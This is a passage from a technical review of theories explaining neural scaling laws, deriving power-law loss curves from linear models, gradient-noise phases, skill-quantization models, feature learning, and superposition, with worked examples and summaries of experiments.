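In a linear model, one can follow every weight throughout training. Gradient descent shrinks the error in each feature exponentially, but much faster for some features than for others. A single exponential does not resemble a neural network's loss curve, but if the features' variances fall as a power of rank, the exponentials can add up to a power law in training time. Its exponent differs from the exponents for data and model size.

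### Adding up the exponentials

Let λ_k be the variance of feature k, and let v_k be the gap between the feature's current weight and the ideal one. If the features are uncorrelated and data are unlimited, the reducible loss is the sum of λ_k·v_k² over all features. Theorists usually let gradient descent minimize half of this, to avoid factors of 2. Each step then multiplies v_k by 1 − ηλ_k, where η is the learning rate. After n small steps, the gap has shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ_k)^n, which is close to e^(−λ_k·ηn). Since ηn is the dynamic time τ,

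v_k(τ) = v_k(0) e^(−λ_k τ)

The limit of infinitely small steps is known as gradient flow. A feature's variance matters twice here: it sets how much an error in the weight costs, and how fast gradient descent corrects that error. Squaring the gaps and adding them up gives the loss:

L(τ) = Σ c_k e^(−2λ_k τ)

If all weights start at zero, c_k is the contribution of feature k to the target. Now suppose that these contributions fall as k^(−a) and the variances as k^(−b), with a and b both above 1. Feature k then decays at a rate proportional to k^(−b). By time τ = k^b, its share of the loss has fallen to e^(−2), or 14% of the original. At any moment, gradient descent has therefore mostly learned the features up to rank

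k* ≈ τ^(1/b)

and has barely started on those far beyond it. The remaining loss is roughly the sum of k^(−a) over ranks above k*, which is proportional to k*^(−(a−1)). Substituting for k* gives the basic result:

L(τ) ∝ τ^(−(a−1)/b)

The cutoff at k* is a shortcut. Replacing the sum with an integral and substituting u = 2k^(−b)τ gives the same power without it, with the coefficient (1/b)·Γ((a−1)/b)·2^(−(a−1)/b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.

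With a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, feature 1 has practically no loss left at τ = 32, feature 16 has 14% of its original loss, and feature 256 still has 94%. At τ = 1,024, feature 16 has practically none left, feature 256 has 14%, and feature 4,096 has 94%. Multiplying the time by 32 has moved the whole pattern to ranks 16 times higher. The loss beyond rank k falls as k^(−0.5), so this shift divides the remaining loss by 4. Each further factor of 32 in time divides it by 4 again, which makes the curve a power law with exponent 0.4, since 32^0.4 = 4.

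A single feature does not produce a power law. If its rate is 1/32, 14% of the loss remains at τ = 32, 1.8% at τ = 64 and 0.03% at τ = 128. Each doubling of the time squares the remaining fraction, so the curve keeps getting steeper on logarithmic axes. Under a power law with exponent 0.4, the loss falls by the same 24% at every doubling. A thousand features with equal rates behave like one, however the target is divided among them, because the same exponential multiplies every term of the sum.

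If the features fall into a few groups, each with a single rate, the loss falls in steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) work through such a case in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions. Group k has about n^k features, each with a variance of about n^(−k), so learning that group takes a time of about n^k. When n is large, the loss drops in separate stages. The power law therefore requires a wide and fairly continuous range of rates. It also ends if the number of features is finite. With M features, the slowest has a rate of M^(−b), and the loss falls exponentially once τ is well beyond M^b.

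*Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (Velikanov and Yarotsky, 2021) obtained this asymptotic formula, including its coefficient, for very wide networks. In the linear model that describes such a network, the features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters, and the corresponding kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Earlier work had justified a power-law spectrum for this kernel either by measurement or in highly symmetric cases. Velikanov and Yarotsky derived one for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and d-dimensional inputs. The kernel has a kink where its two inputs coincide, which makes the variances fall as k^(−(1+1/d)).

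The exponent of the loss also depends on the target. If the target is 1 inside some region and 0 outside, as in classification, the loss falls as τ^(−1/(d+1)). If a random wide ReLU network generates the target, the loss falls as τ^(−3/(d+1)). For four-dimensional inputs (d = 4), these exponents are 0.2 and 0.6. Numerical experiments with two and four dimensions confirmed both formulas. The conference version, *Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, also shows that the spectrum takes longer to settle into its final power law when the inputs have more dimensions, so a training run on high-dimensional data may end before the asymptotic formula applies.

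### Running out of time, data or parameters

The derivation so far assumes unlimited data and an unlimited model. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan limit both in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). Like Maloney and colleagues, they give the learner N random mixtures of hidden features and D examples, but they follow gradient flow from the start of training instead of solving for the final weights. The mixtures stand in for the features of a finite-width network, which are combinations of the features of an infinitely wide one.

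Let v now be the list of all gaps between the ideal weights and the learner's effective weights. Without label noise, it changes according to

dv/dτ = −(AᵀA/N)(ΨᵀΨ/D) v

The matrix A holds the mixing coefficients, and Ψ holds the feature values, with one row for each example. If N and D are infinite, the first bracket becomes the identity matrix and the second becomes a diagonal matrix of the variances λ_k. The error along each feature then decays independently, as before. If N or D is finite, the product of the brackets has rank at most min(N, D), so the error never shrinks in the remaining directions. The matrices also couple the features, so correcting one feature's weight disturbs the others.

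To solve these coupled equations, Bordelon and colleagues use dynamical mean-field theory, a method physicists developed for large disordered systems such as spin glasses. It replaces the individual weights with two kinds of averages. A correlation function compares the errors at two times, and when the times are the same it equals the reducible test loss. A response function measures how much a small push at one time affects the system at a later time. In a large system, these averages hardly depend on which examples and mixtures were drawn. Each feature then evolves as if it were alone, with a random force and a memory of its own past that together account for the effect of all the other features.

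The solution is simplest as a function of frequency ω, where low frequencies correspond to late times. The following function describes how much of the initial error in feature k survives:

H_k(ω) = 1 / (iω + λ_k R₁(ω) R₃(ω))

The response function R₁ captures the effect of limited data, and R₃ captures the effect of limited model size. Both equal 1 when data and size are unlimited, and H_k is then the Fourier transform of the simple exponential e^(−λ_k τ). In general, R₁ is 1 minus a sum over all features divided by D, and R₃ is 1 minus the same sum divided by N. The sum is roughly the number of features learned so far. As it approaches D or N, the corresponding response function approaches zero and learning stalls.

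When only the model's size limits the loss, the average fraction of error left in feature k at the end of training is about 1/(1 + (N/k)^b). This is close to 0 for ranks well below N and close to 1 for ranks well above it. When only data limit the loss, the same formula applies with D in place of N. In both cases, the loss is again the sum of k^(−a) over the unlearned features. The last two columns of the table below use a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the values in Bordelon and colleagues' simulations.

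| What limits the loss | Features learned | Exponent of the loss | Value | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time τ | τ^(1/b) | (a−1)/b | 0.4 | 5.7 times |
| Examples D | D | a−1 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Parameters N | N | a−1 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Compute C = Nτ, split in the best way | C^(1/(1+b)) | (a−1)/(1+b) | 0.222 | 23 times |

Letting τ go to infinity recovers the exponents of the trained-optimum explanations. When a equals b, the exponent for data and size becomes b − 1, as Bahri and colleagues and Maloney and colleagues had found. Training time has a separate exponent because weak features are slow to learn. Each additional example or parameter lets the learner pick up about one more feature, whatever that feature's rank. But learning features up to twice the rank takes 2^b times as long, about 2.4 times in this case. The time exponent is therefore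 always smaller than the exponent for data and size in this model, and it is the only one of the three that depends on b once the task exponent a is fixed.

The simulations followed all these power laws. They also showed that the effect of model size depends on when one measures it. Early in training, a model of size N differs from an infinitely large one by an amount proportional to 1/N, so doubling N halves the difference. At the end of training, doubling N reduces the loss by only 29%, because the exponent is 0.5. Limited data have the same two effects. This is one explanation for why experiments find both an exponent of 1, as in Bahri and colleagues' variance-limited cases, and much smaller ones.

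Averaging the predictions of many small models removes the part of the final plateau that is noise from each model's choice of mixtures. The rest remains because none of the models learns the features beyond rank N. Bordelon and colleagues find that one larger model does better than the averaged small models for the same compute.

Limited data also create a gap between training and test loss. It starts out proportional to 1/D and grows as the learner goes over the same examples again and again. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that with random mixtures the test loss can even rise for a while when the labels contain no noise, particularly if N and D are nearly equal. When the learner uses the features directly and the labels are free of noise, the sum

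L(τ, D) ≈ c₁ τ^(−(a−1)/b) + c₂ D^(−(a−1))

is a rough approximation. It has the additive form of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and it leaves out terms in which time and data act together.

### Splitting a compute budget

If data are plentiful, only time and model size limit the loss. Write r_t for the time exponent and r_N for the size exponent, and approximate the reducible loss as τ^(−r_t) + N^(−r_N). At a fixed compute budget C = Nτ, a larger model must train for a shorter time, τ = C/N, so the loss is

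C^(−r_t) N^(r_t) + N^(−r_N)

The first term grows with N and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives r_t τ^(−r_t) = r_N N^(−r_N), and therefore

N ∝ C^(r_t/(r_t+r_N)), τ ∝ C^(r_N/(r_t+r_N)), L ∝ C^(−r_t r_N/(r_t+r_N))

With r_t = (a−1)/b and r_N = a−1, the best model size grows as C^(1/(1+b)) and the best training time as C^(b/(1+b)). In the example, with 100 times the compute, the best model is 7.7 times as large and is trained for 12.9 times as long. Halving the loss takes 4 times the parameters and 5.7 times the training time, which multiply to the factor of 23 in the table.

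The optimal split between size and time depends only on b, though the exponent a affects how fast the loss falls with compute. At the minimum, unfinished training always contributes b times as much to the reducible loss as limited size does. A compute-optimal run in this model therefore stops well before the loss saturates.

Since b is above 1, training time should grow faster than model size, though nearly in proportion to it when b is close to 1. Bordelon and colleagues consider this consistent with the slight asymmetry that Hoffmann and colleagues measured in language models and with a larger one that other researchers found in simple image networks. This support is weak because nobody measured b independently for those networks, and some b just above 1 will match any slight asymmetry in this direction.

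### One pass over the data

Bordelon and colleagues find that the data plateau disappears in one-pass training, where the learner has no fixed dataset to exhaust. Small batches raise the loss by making the gradient noisy, but they don't create a floor that depends on the batch size.

In one-pass training, more data helps only because it allows more steps. The data exponent therefore equals the time exponent, which is 0.4 in the example, rather than the 0.5 reached by training to convergence on each dataset. Increasing the data 16-fold reduces the reducible loss by a factor of about 3 in one-pass training and 4 at convergence.

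When a equals b, the one-pass exponent is (b−1)/b, the same as for Hutter's memorizing learner. Hutter's learner has loss left because the rarer items have not yet appeared in its training data, while gradient descent has loss left because it has not taken enough steps to fit the weak features, even though they are present in every example.

In *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved the one-pass result, with upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor for any finite N and D. Bordelon and colleagues had used methods from physics that are not fully rigorous, and had obtained each exponent by letting the other resources go to infinity. Lin and colleagues assume Gaussian features, noisy labels, one example per step and a learning rate that halves at regular intervals. For tasks with a no larger than b, the loss is the irreducible loss plus a term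 proportional to N^(−(a−1)) and one proportional to (γD/log D)^(−(a−1)/b), where γ is the initial learning rate. The quantity γD/log D is proportional to the sum of the learning rates, so the second term is again a power of dynamic time.

Lin and colleagues' proof also suggests why Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language-model loss has no term that rises with model size. Textbook statistics predicts such a rise beyond some size, because a model with more parameters fits more of the noise in its training labels. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, fitting one feature from noisy labels adds about 1/D to the loss, so the total added loss is about the number of fitted features divided by D. One pass over the data fits only about τ^(1/b) features, however many parameters the model has. When a is at most b, the added loss never exceeds a constant multiple of the other terms, so it does not change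 the exponents. The researchers suggest that large language models follow similarly simple formulas because they, too, are underfitted. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues needed a more complicated formula for models trained on repeated data.

In simulations with a = b = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for size and 0.34 for data, against predictions of 0.5 and 0.33. With a = b = 2, they were 1.07 and 0.49, against 1 and 0.5.

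Label noise matters more for easier tasks, where a lies between b and b + 1, as in the example with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25. At a constant initial learning rate, the error from fitting noise falls only as about D^(−0.2), while the error from unlearned features falls as D^(−0.4), so the noise error would eventually dominate. A lower learning rate reduces the noise error because the model fits fewer features. The best compromise is an initial rate proportional to D^(−1/6), which makes both errors fall as D^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms. In general, this optimal data exponent is (a−1)/a. It equals one-third here only because a is 1.5, and is unrelated to the one-third laws that other researchers propose for language models. The compute exponent drops from 0.222 to 0.2.

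If one pass has too few steps to learn the weak features, going over the data again should help. In *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026), the batch sizes in one-pass training must add up to the number of examples, but the number of steps can vary freely when examples repeat. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) reports simulations with a = 1.5, b = 2 and noisy labels. One pass should give a data exponent of (a−1)/b, or 1/4. The simulations with repeated data used about D^(4/3) steps, for which the time law predicts an exponent of 1/3. The loss did fall faster with D than in one-pass training, as long as the dataset was small relative to the model. Up to a certain number of passes, reused examples lowered the loss as much as fresh ones. Chai and Xiong's language models behaved similarly on their second pass.

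### When gradient noise sets the pace

Even with perfect labels, a gradient estimated from a few examples is noisy. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, calculated what this noise does to one-pass training in the same random-mixture model. Their equation for the expected loss after r steps is

L(r) = F(r) + Σ K(r−1−s) L(s), summed over all earlier steps s

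Here F is the loss that gradient descent would have without noise. Each step adds noise in proportion to the loss at that moment, because the gradient is proportional to the prediction errors. Later steps gradually remove it, and K measures how much is left. For b above 1 and a constant learning rate, the solution behaves like a sum of up to four terms:

- τ^(−(a−1)/b), from features that training has not reached yet;
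- N^(−(a−1)), or N^(−b) if a exceeds b + 1, from the limited size of the model;
- N^(−1)·τ^(−(1−1/b)), which appears only if a exceeds b + 1. The random mixing spreads a small part of each strong feature over many weak directions, where gradient descent is slow to correct it;
- τ^(−(2−1/b)), from gradient noise.

Bordelon and colleagues' compute law uses only the first two terms. It is correct when those two determine the best trade-off, but for easier tasks the others take over:

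| Task | What balances at the best model size | Compute exponent | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| a below b + 1 | Unreached features and limited size | (a−1)/(b+1) | C^(1/(b+1)) |
| a between b + 1 and 2b | Unreached features and spread-out features | (a−1)/a | C^((a−b)/a) |
| a above 2b | Gradient noise and spread-out features | 1 − 1/(2b) | C^(1/2) |

The worked example belongs in the first row. Its noise term falls as τ^(−1.2), much faster than the τ^(−0.4) term from the unreached features, so gradient noise doesn't change the exponents. In the last row, the compute exponent no longer depends on the task. A different optimizer might improve that exponent, since the noise comes from the training method.

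For very easy tasks, Bordelon and colleagues calculate that the size exponent can reach at most 2b, while Paquette and colleagues calculate a limit of b. The lower limit is correct for the total loss, because the derivation of 2b leaves out the variance due to the random mixtures, which falls only as N^(−b).

Paquette and colleagues found four more phases with b below 1. In these phases, adding features increases the total variance without limit, so the learning rate must shrink as the model grows. Gradient noise limits two of them. In three of the seven phases, including the last row of the table, the best model size grows as the square root of compute for any a and b. Paquette and colleagues suggest that this could be a universal rule that explains Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that model size and data should grow in proportion. However, the linear model can also produce nearly the same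 split between model size and data in other cases, such as when b is just above 1 in the first row.

In simulations at the boundary between the second and third rows, with models of 200 to 12,800 parameters, the measured compute exponent was 0.648, and the predicted value was 0.643. Two methods of fitting the best model size gave exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, compared with a predicted 0.5. Elsewhere, the measured exponents were still changing at the largest scales reachable in a day on one A100 graphics processor, especially near some phase boundaries. Part of a measured curve can therefore look straight but have a slope that differs from the final exponent, even in a model that obeys an exact power law in the limit.

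### Noise that does not fade

Gradient noise in Paquette and colleagues' model fades as the loss falls. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) instead add noise of constant strength to every weight throughout training. They also include weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero. The learner uses the same features as the process that generates the labels, so there is no random mixing. The mean-field theory therefore needs only one response function and one correlation function, and the correlation function directly gives the test loss.

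With limited data, each feature's rate of learning depends on its own past through a memory term that all features share, so the slow features delay the fast ones. Ignoring this term brings back the independent exponentials, which fall faster than the true error. In the limit of infinite training time and no noise, the theory reproduces earlier results for trained kernel models.

Kramp and colleagues sum the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, so more data speed up learning. In their power-law analysis, a equals b, and the error from unlearned features falls as (Dτ)^(−(b−1)/b), which is the basic time law with Dτ in place of τ. The error from the added noise grows as D^(−(b−1)/b)·τ^(1/b). Each feature that training has reached contributes about the same amount of noise, and the number of such features grows as τ^(1/b).

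The total loss therefore falls, reaches a minimum and rises again. Both errors contain the same power of D, so the best stopping time does not depend on the amount of data. It is (b−1)/(2bT) for noise of variance 2T. With b = 1.5, this is 1/(6T), so halving the noise variance doubles the best stopping time. Simulations with 100 features and 100 examples confirmed that the stopping time is inversely proportional to the noise variance. Weight decay limited the late rise in loss but hardly changed the minimum. The power laws were only approximate at these sizes, because a finite list of features has a shorter tail than the formula assumes.

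### A test on image networks

All these derivations assume that features stay fixed during training. Bordelon and colleagues tested how far their results carry over to neural networks by training residual networks, a common type of image network, to distinguish animate from inanimate objects. They used CIFAR-5M, which contains several million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10.

They first calculated the neural tangent kernels of untrained networks of several widths. The variances fell as about k^(−2.0), so b is 2. The part of the task that the first k features leave unexplained fell as k^(−0.15), so a is 1.15. These values put the task in the first row of the phase table, far from the phases limited by gradient noise. The predicted compute exponent is 0.15/3, or 0.05, so halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute.

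The researchers then trained linearized versions of the networks, in which the output is linear in the weights and the features stay fixed at their initial values. The best loss at each compute budget closely followed the predicted C^(−0.05). This tests the theory because both exponents came from the untrained networks, not from the loss curves.

Ordinary versions of the same networks did much better. Over 64 passes through the data, their loss fell faster with compute than the theory allows, because they changed their features as they learned. Repeated measurements of the features during training show some of these changes. In a network of width 128, the spectrum flattened quickly, its exponent falling from 2.0 to about 1.4, and the strongest feature explained a growing share of the task.

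Bordelon and colleagues tried to repair the theory by using the trained network's features in place of the original ones, but the predicted loss curve was still too shallow. The kernel kept changing throughout training, so no single pair of exponents a and b described the whole run.

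## Power laws from skills and features learned one after another

In a linear model, the error in every feature starts to shrink at the first training step. In a neural network, however, the loss on a particular kind of problem can stay flat for much of a run and then drop abruptly, while the average loss over all problems declines smoothly. Several theories model the smooth curve as the combined effect of many such drops. In some of these theories, the network's features also change during training.

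### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that prediction depends on a large collection of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. They assume that a network has either learned a skill or not, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that how often a skill is needed falls as a power of its rank, p_k ∝ k^(−b), with b above 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one skill, and learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. Once a network has learned n skills, its reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it hasn't learned, which falls as n^(−(b−1)). Hutter used the same sum for memorized items.

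A further assumption about each resource turns the number of skills into a scaling law:

| Resource | Assumption | Skills learned | Exponent of the loss | Value for b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | Every skill takes up the same number of parameters | N | b − 1 | 0.4 |
| Examples D, many passes | Every skill requires the same minimum number of examples | D^(1/b) | (b−1)/b | 0.29 |
| Steps, one pass | The time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency | steps^(1/b) | (b−1)/b | 0.29 |

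With b = 1.4, learning twice as many skills lowers the reducible loss by 24%. This takes twice the parameters, but 2.6 times the examples or steps.

The total curve does not reveal how abruptly the network learns each skill. Suppose the fraction of loss left on skill k depends only on p_k·τ, through some function F that starts at 1 and falls quickly to 0. Replacing the sum over skills with an integral and substituting u = p_k·τ gives

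Σ p_k F(p_k τ) ∝ τ^(−(b−1)/b) ∫ u^(−1/b) F(u) du

The integral does not depend on τ, so a sudden step, an S-shaped curve and the exponential of the linear models all give the same power of τ, with different coefficients.

Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial task called multitask sparse parity, in which each input is a string of bits. The first 500 bits identify one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own set of three bits among the other 100, and the answer is whether an odd number of those three are ones. The network has to learn which three bits each subtask uses. The researchers gave the subtasks frequencies with b = 1.4 and trained networks with one hidden layer. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, usually earlier for the more common subtasks, and the average loss followed an approximate power law.

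The measured exponents did not quite match the predictions. For steps, the exponent was about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The time to learn a subtask grew as p_k^(−0.81) rather than p_k^(−1), but this alone would raise the exponent only to 0.35. The finite number of subtasks probably explains part of the remaining gap. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates the step exponent. It proposes the Domino model instead, in which steps and parameters have equal exponents, so the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time.

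For language models, the evidence is much weaker. Across six models of the Pythia suite, the loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, which implies b = 1.083. To look for skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose loss had similar gradients, reasoning that similar gradients point to the same mechanism inside the network. Many groups reflected a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell as rank to the power −1.24, with an uncertainty that the researchers put at 0.2 or more. Any b from 1.04 to 1.44 would fit, so this result hardly tests the theory. On the parity task, the same method gave a power of about −1.1 when the true value was −1.4.

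Most tokens also improved gradually over several model sizes instead of in one jump. The quantization model can accommodate this if such tokens depend on many skills at once, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They consider discreteness their riskiest assumption. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) drops this assumption. In its model, networks learn subtasks gradually and in parallel, and the power-law distribution of subtasks follows from the way data form clusters instead of being assumed.

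In the original model, parameters and data separately limit the number of skills. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), they jointly determine that number, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available.

### A solvable model of the parity task

Michaud and colleagues assumed that rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive this from gradient descent in a simplified model of the parity task. The model already contains the correct parity function for each skill and only has to learn how strongly to apply it. This strength is the product of two weights, which imitates the two layers of a network. With squared error and a target strength of 1, the strength R_k of skill k follows

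R_k(τ) = 1 / (1 + (1/R_k(0) − 1) e^(−2p_k τ))

The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so two small weights grow slowly at first and then faster as each increases the other's gradient. If the strength starts at 0.01, it reaches 10% of the target when 2p_k·τ is 2.4, 50% at 4.6 and 90% at 6.8. A skill that is ten times rarer follows the same S-shaped curve ten times more slowly.

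Nam and colleagues assume that skill frequencies follow the power law, that all skills have the same target strength, and that skills are completely independent. From these assumptions they derive the exponents in the table above, their coefficients, and a compute exponent of (b−1)/(b+1). The exponents are the same as the fixed-feature exponents for a task with a = b, except that the data exponent is (b−1)/b, as for Hutter's learner, instead of b − 1.

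Because a real network has to discover the parity functions, the researchers calibrated one constant for each resource by training a two-layer network on a single skill. The skill's strength grew 22 times more slowly in this network than in the original model, and learning the skill required about 800 examples and four hidden units. With these constants fixed, they predicted when a network would learn each of five skills with b = 1.6. The fifth skill is 13 times rarer than the first, so it should take 13 times as long to appear.

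The predictions matched the onset of all five skills as training time, data or width increased. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill because it used several hidden units that converged at different rates. It also learned more abruptly as the dataset grew. The results for width varied from run to run because some networks used their few units for rarer skills. In a transformer trained with b = 1.9, the time at which skill k appeared was proportional to k^1.9, as predicted. Five skills are too few to produce a power law in the total loss, so these experiments test the timing of the skills and not the loss exponent.

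### Neurons as skills

In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025), the network has to learn its features, and the power law is in the target rather than the inputs. The inputs are random vectors with the same Gaussian distribution in every direction. The target is a sum of many neurons that each respond to a different direction, and the strength of the kth neuron is proportional to k^(−q), with q above 1/2. A student network with m neurons learns both layers by gradient descent on fresh examples.

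A student neuron starts out pointing in a random direction and receives only a weak signal until it happens to align with a target neuron. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the target neuron's strength, so the network learns neuron k at a time proportional to k^q. The loss then drops by an amount proportional to k^(−2q). Adding up the neurons it has not yet learned gives

L ∝ τ^(−(2q−1)/q)

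until the loss levels off at a value that falls as m^(−(2q−1)), ignoring logarithms. The time law is the fixed-feature formula (a−1)/b with a = 2q and b = q, although b now describes the target.

Michaud and colleagues assumed that skills don't interfere with one another, and Nam and colleagues built this into their model. Ren and colleagues prove that this assumption is approximately true for their network when the initial weights are very small and the input has many more dimensions than there are target neurons. Small student neurons hardly affect one another. Once a student neuron matches a target neuron, the error from that target disappears and no longer pulls other student neurons toward it.

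Their proof also shows that the dynamic exponent, which describes a single run, differs from the optimal data exponent. Weaker neurons require a smaller learning rate, because gradient noise would otherwise drown out their signal. The largest learning rate that works for the kth neuron is proportional to k^(−q), so the number of steps grows as k^(2q) instead of k^q. With the learning rate tuned for each data budget, the loss therefore falls as D^(−(2q−1)/(2q)), half the exponent within a single run. For q = 0.8, the exponent is 0.375 with tuning and 0.75 within a single run.

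### Plateaus and power laws as limits of one flow

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, argue that many architectures share these dynamics early in training. A layer is usually a sum over interchangeable units, such as neurons or attention heads. Swapping two units leaves the output unchanged, and in most architectures a unit whose weights are all zero has no gradient. When all weights are close to zero, the layer's output therefore has the approximate form

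f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Tr[W Wᵀ A(x)]

Here W has one column of weights for each unit, f₀ is the output with zero weights, and the matrix A(x) contains everything specific to the architecture.

Training this quadratic form can be solved in special cases, such as when the matrices A(x) share the same eigenvectors and the resulting features are uncorrelated. Each feature then follows an S-shaped curve like the one in Nam and colleagues' model. A feature that starts at size ε and grows at rate g_k appears at about time (1/g_k)·ln(1/ε). If ε is 0.01, two features with growth rates of 1 and 1/2 appear at times 4.6 and 9.2. Their rises from 10% to 90% take 4.4 and 8.8 units of time, so they overlap. If ε is 10^(−8), the features appear at times 18.4 and 36.8, but the rises take the same time as before, so a clear plateau separates them.

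With many features, the plateaus become too short to see. If the growth rate of the kth feature falls as k^(−b) and its contribution to the loss as k^(−a), then the loss follows L ∝ τ^(−(a−1)/b) in the limit of small initial weights. Ziyin and colleagues derive this formula but assume both power laws. The growth rate here is the correlation between the feature and the target, whereas in a fixed-feature model it is the variance of the feature alone. Applying the formula therefore requires measuring b from the growth rates, not from the spectrum of the inputs.

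In experiments with small perceptrons, convolutional networks and attention layers, the quadratic form closely matched the original network when the initial weights were small but visibly departed from it when they were 20 times larger. The researchers also built a network whose units each received one wave-like component of the input, with power laws in both the input scales and the target. Its loss followed the predicted power law. A standard network trained on the raw input did not show a power law, so the quadratic form is not enough to produce one without the assumed structure.

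### Which tasks gain from changing features

In these models, each feature or neuron grows at its own rate. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, study a case in which learning speeds up all features together. They extend their 2024 fixed-feature model by training both the matrix that mixes the features and the weights on top of it, which makes the model resemble a two-layer linear network. They assume that the variances and target contributions of the initial features follow power laws, and derive how the loss falls.

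Let r = (a−1)/b be the time exponent with fixed features, and suppose that the loss now falls as τ^(−χ) with an unknown χ. The solution shows that, if χ is below 1, the features grow in strength as τ^(1−χ). The accumulated learning for feature k is then proportional to λ_k·τ^(2−χ) instead of λ_k·τ, where λ_k is its initial variance. Putting τ^(2−χ) in place of τ in the fixed-feature law gives a loss of τ^(−r(2−χ)). This has to agree with τ^(−χ), so

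χ = r(2 − χ), and therefore χ = 2r/(1 + r)

This applies to hard tasks, for which r is below 1, which means a is below b + 1. For easier tasks, changing the features lowers the loss but leaves the exponent at r. The difference comes from the size of the ideal weights. In a two-layer network, larger weights in one layer speed up learning in the other. On a hard task, the squares of the ideal weights add up to infinity, so the weights keep growing as the network learns more features, and learning keeps accelerating. On an easier task, the sum is finite, so the acceleration levels off.

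For the earlier example with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the time exponent rises from 0.4 to 0.57, so halving the reducible loss takes 3.4 times the training instead of 5.7. When r is small, the time exponent nearly doubles. The model-size exponent stays at a − 1 because the network can only recombine the features it started with. With training time and model size balanced, the compute exponent rises from 0.222 to 0.267.

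The researchers tested the formula on nonlinear networks with four layers, trained to fit functions on a circle. They set r by choosing how quickly the function's components shrank at higher frequencies. The measured slopes closely matched the prediction for values of r between 0.1 and 1.5. They also matched closely for convolutional networks trained on a million artificial handwritten digits, where r was 0.30 and the predicted exponent was 0.46.

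On CIFAR-5M, r is 0.075, so the prediction is 0.14. Residual networks followed this prediction at first but later improved faster. The theory explains part of the advantage that the fixed-feature model did not predict on this dataset. Its main restriction is probably that the learned features must be combinations of the initial ones. It also covers only squared error and plain gradient descent.

### Gradient descent and sign descent on word frequencies

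The models so far mostly require b above 1, but word frequencies in text roughly follow Zipf's law, for which b is 1. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, examine this case with a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. The model has one weight for each pair of tokens and is trained with squared error. They assume that token frequencies fall as k^(−b), and that the frequencies of the tokens following any given token, once sorted, do too.

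The variances of the features are then the token frequencies, so gradient descent fits the predictions that follow common tokens first. With b above 1, the loss falls as the power law τ^(−(b−1)/b), however large the vocabulary is. With b = 1, the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps instead of as a power law. This is because tokens ranked 10 to 100 account for about as much of the loss as those ranked 100 to 1,000, but the second group takes ten times as long to learn. For a large vocabulary of V tokens, reducing the excess loss to a fraction ε of its initial value takes about ½·V^(1−ε) steps. With 32,000 tokens, halving it takes roughly 90 steps and reducing it to a tenth takes roughly 5,700.

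Sign descent, a common stand-in for the optimizer Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Weights for rare tokens therefore move as fast as those for common ones. But a weight that has reached its target keeps jumping back and forth across it, so longer runs require smaller steps. With the step size tuned for each run length, sign descent needs a number of steps proportional to √(V/ε). In the same example, it takes about 210 steps to cut the excess loss to a tenth of its initial value.

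When b is above 1, gradient descent becomes the better method for large vocabularies. Its number of steps no longer depends on the vocabulary size V, while sign descent still needs about √V steps because each extra weight adds to the error from jumping back and forth. The form of the scaling law therefore also depends on b. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the number of steps grew with vocabulary size about as predicted for both methods. The analysis covers training on the full dataset without momentum, and Kunstner and Bach leave cross-entropy for future work.

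### When features share dimensions

In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test how superposition changes the loss curve of a small artificial model. Superposition means storing more features than the model has dimensions. Feature k of the 1,024 input features is active with a probability proportional to k^(−b), and the target multiplies it by k^(−q). The student compresses the features into K dimensions with a fixed random matrix, transforms the result with a trainable matrix, and expands it back. A trainable bias and a ReLU function then suppress some of the interference between features.

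If K is 1,024 and every feature has its own dimension, the model is linear. The features' contributions to the target fall as k^(−(b+2q)), so a is b + 2q, and the time exponent is (b+2q−1)/b. Chen and colleagues derive this and confirm it in simulations. With K between 128 and 512, the exponent was close to 1 in the middle part of training for all the values of b and q they tried. With b = 1.1 and q = 0, it was about 1, compared with about 0.09 for the linear model. The smaller models' advantage is temporary because they cannot represent all the features accurately and eventually reach a plateau.

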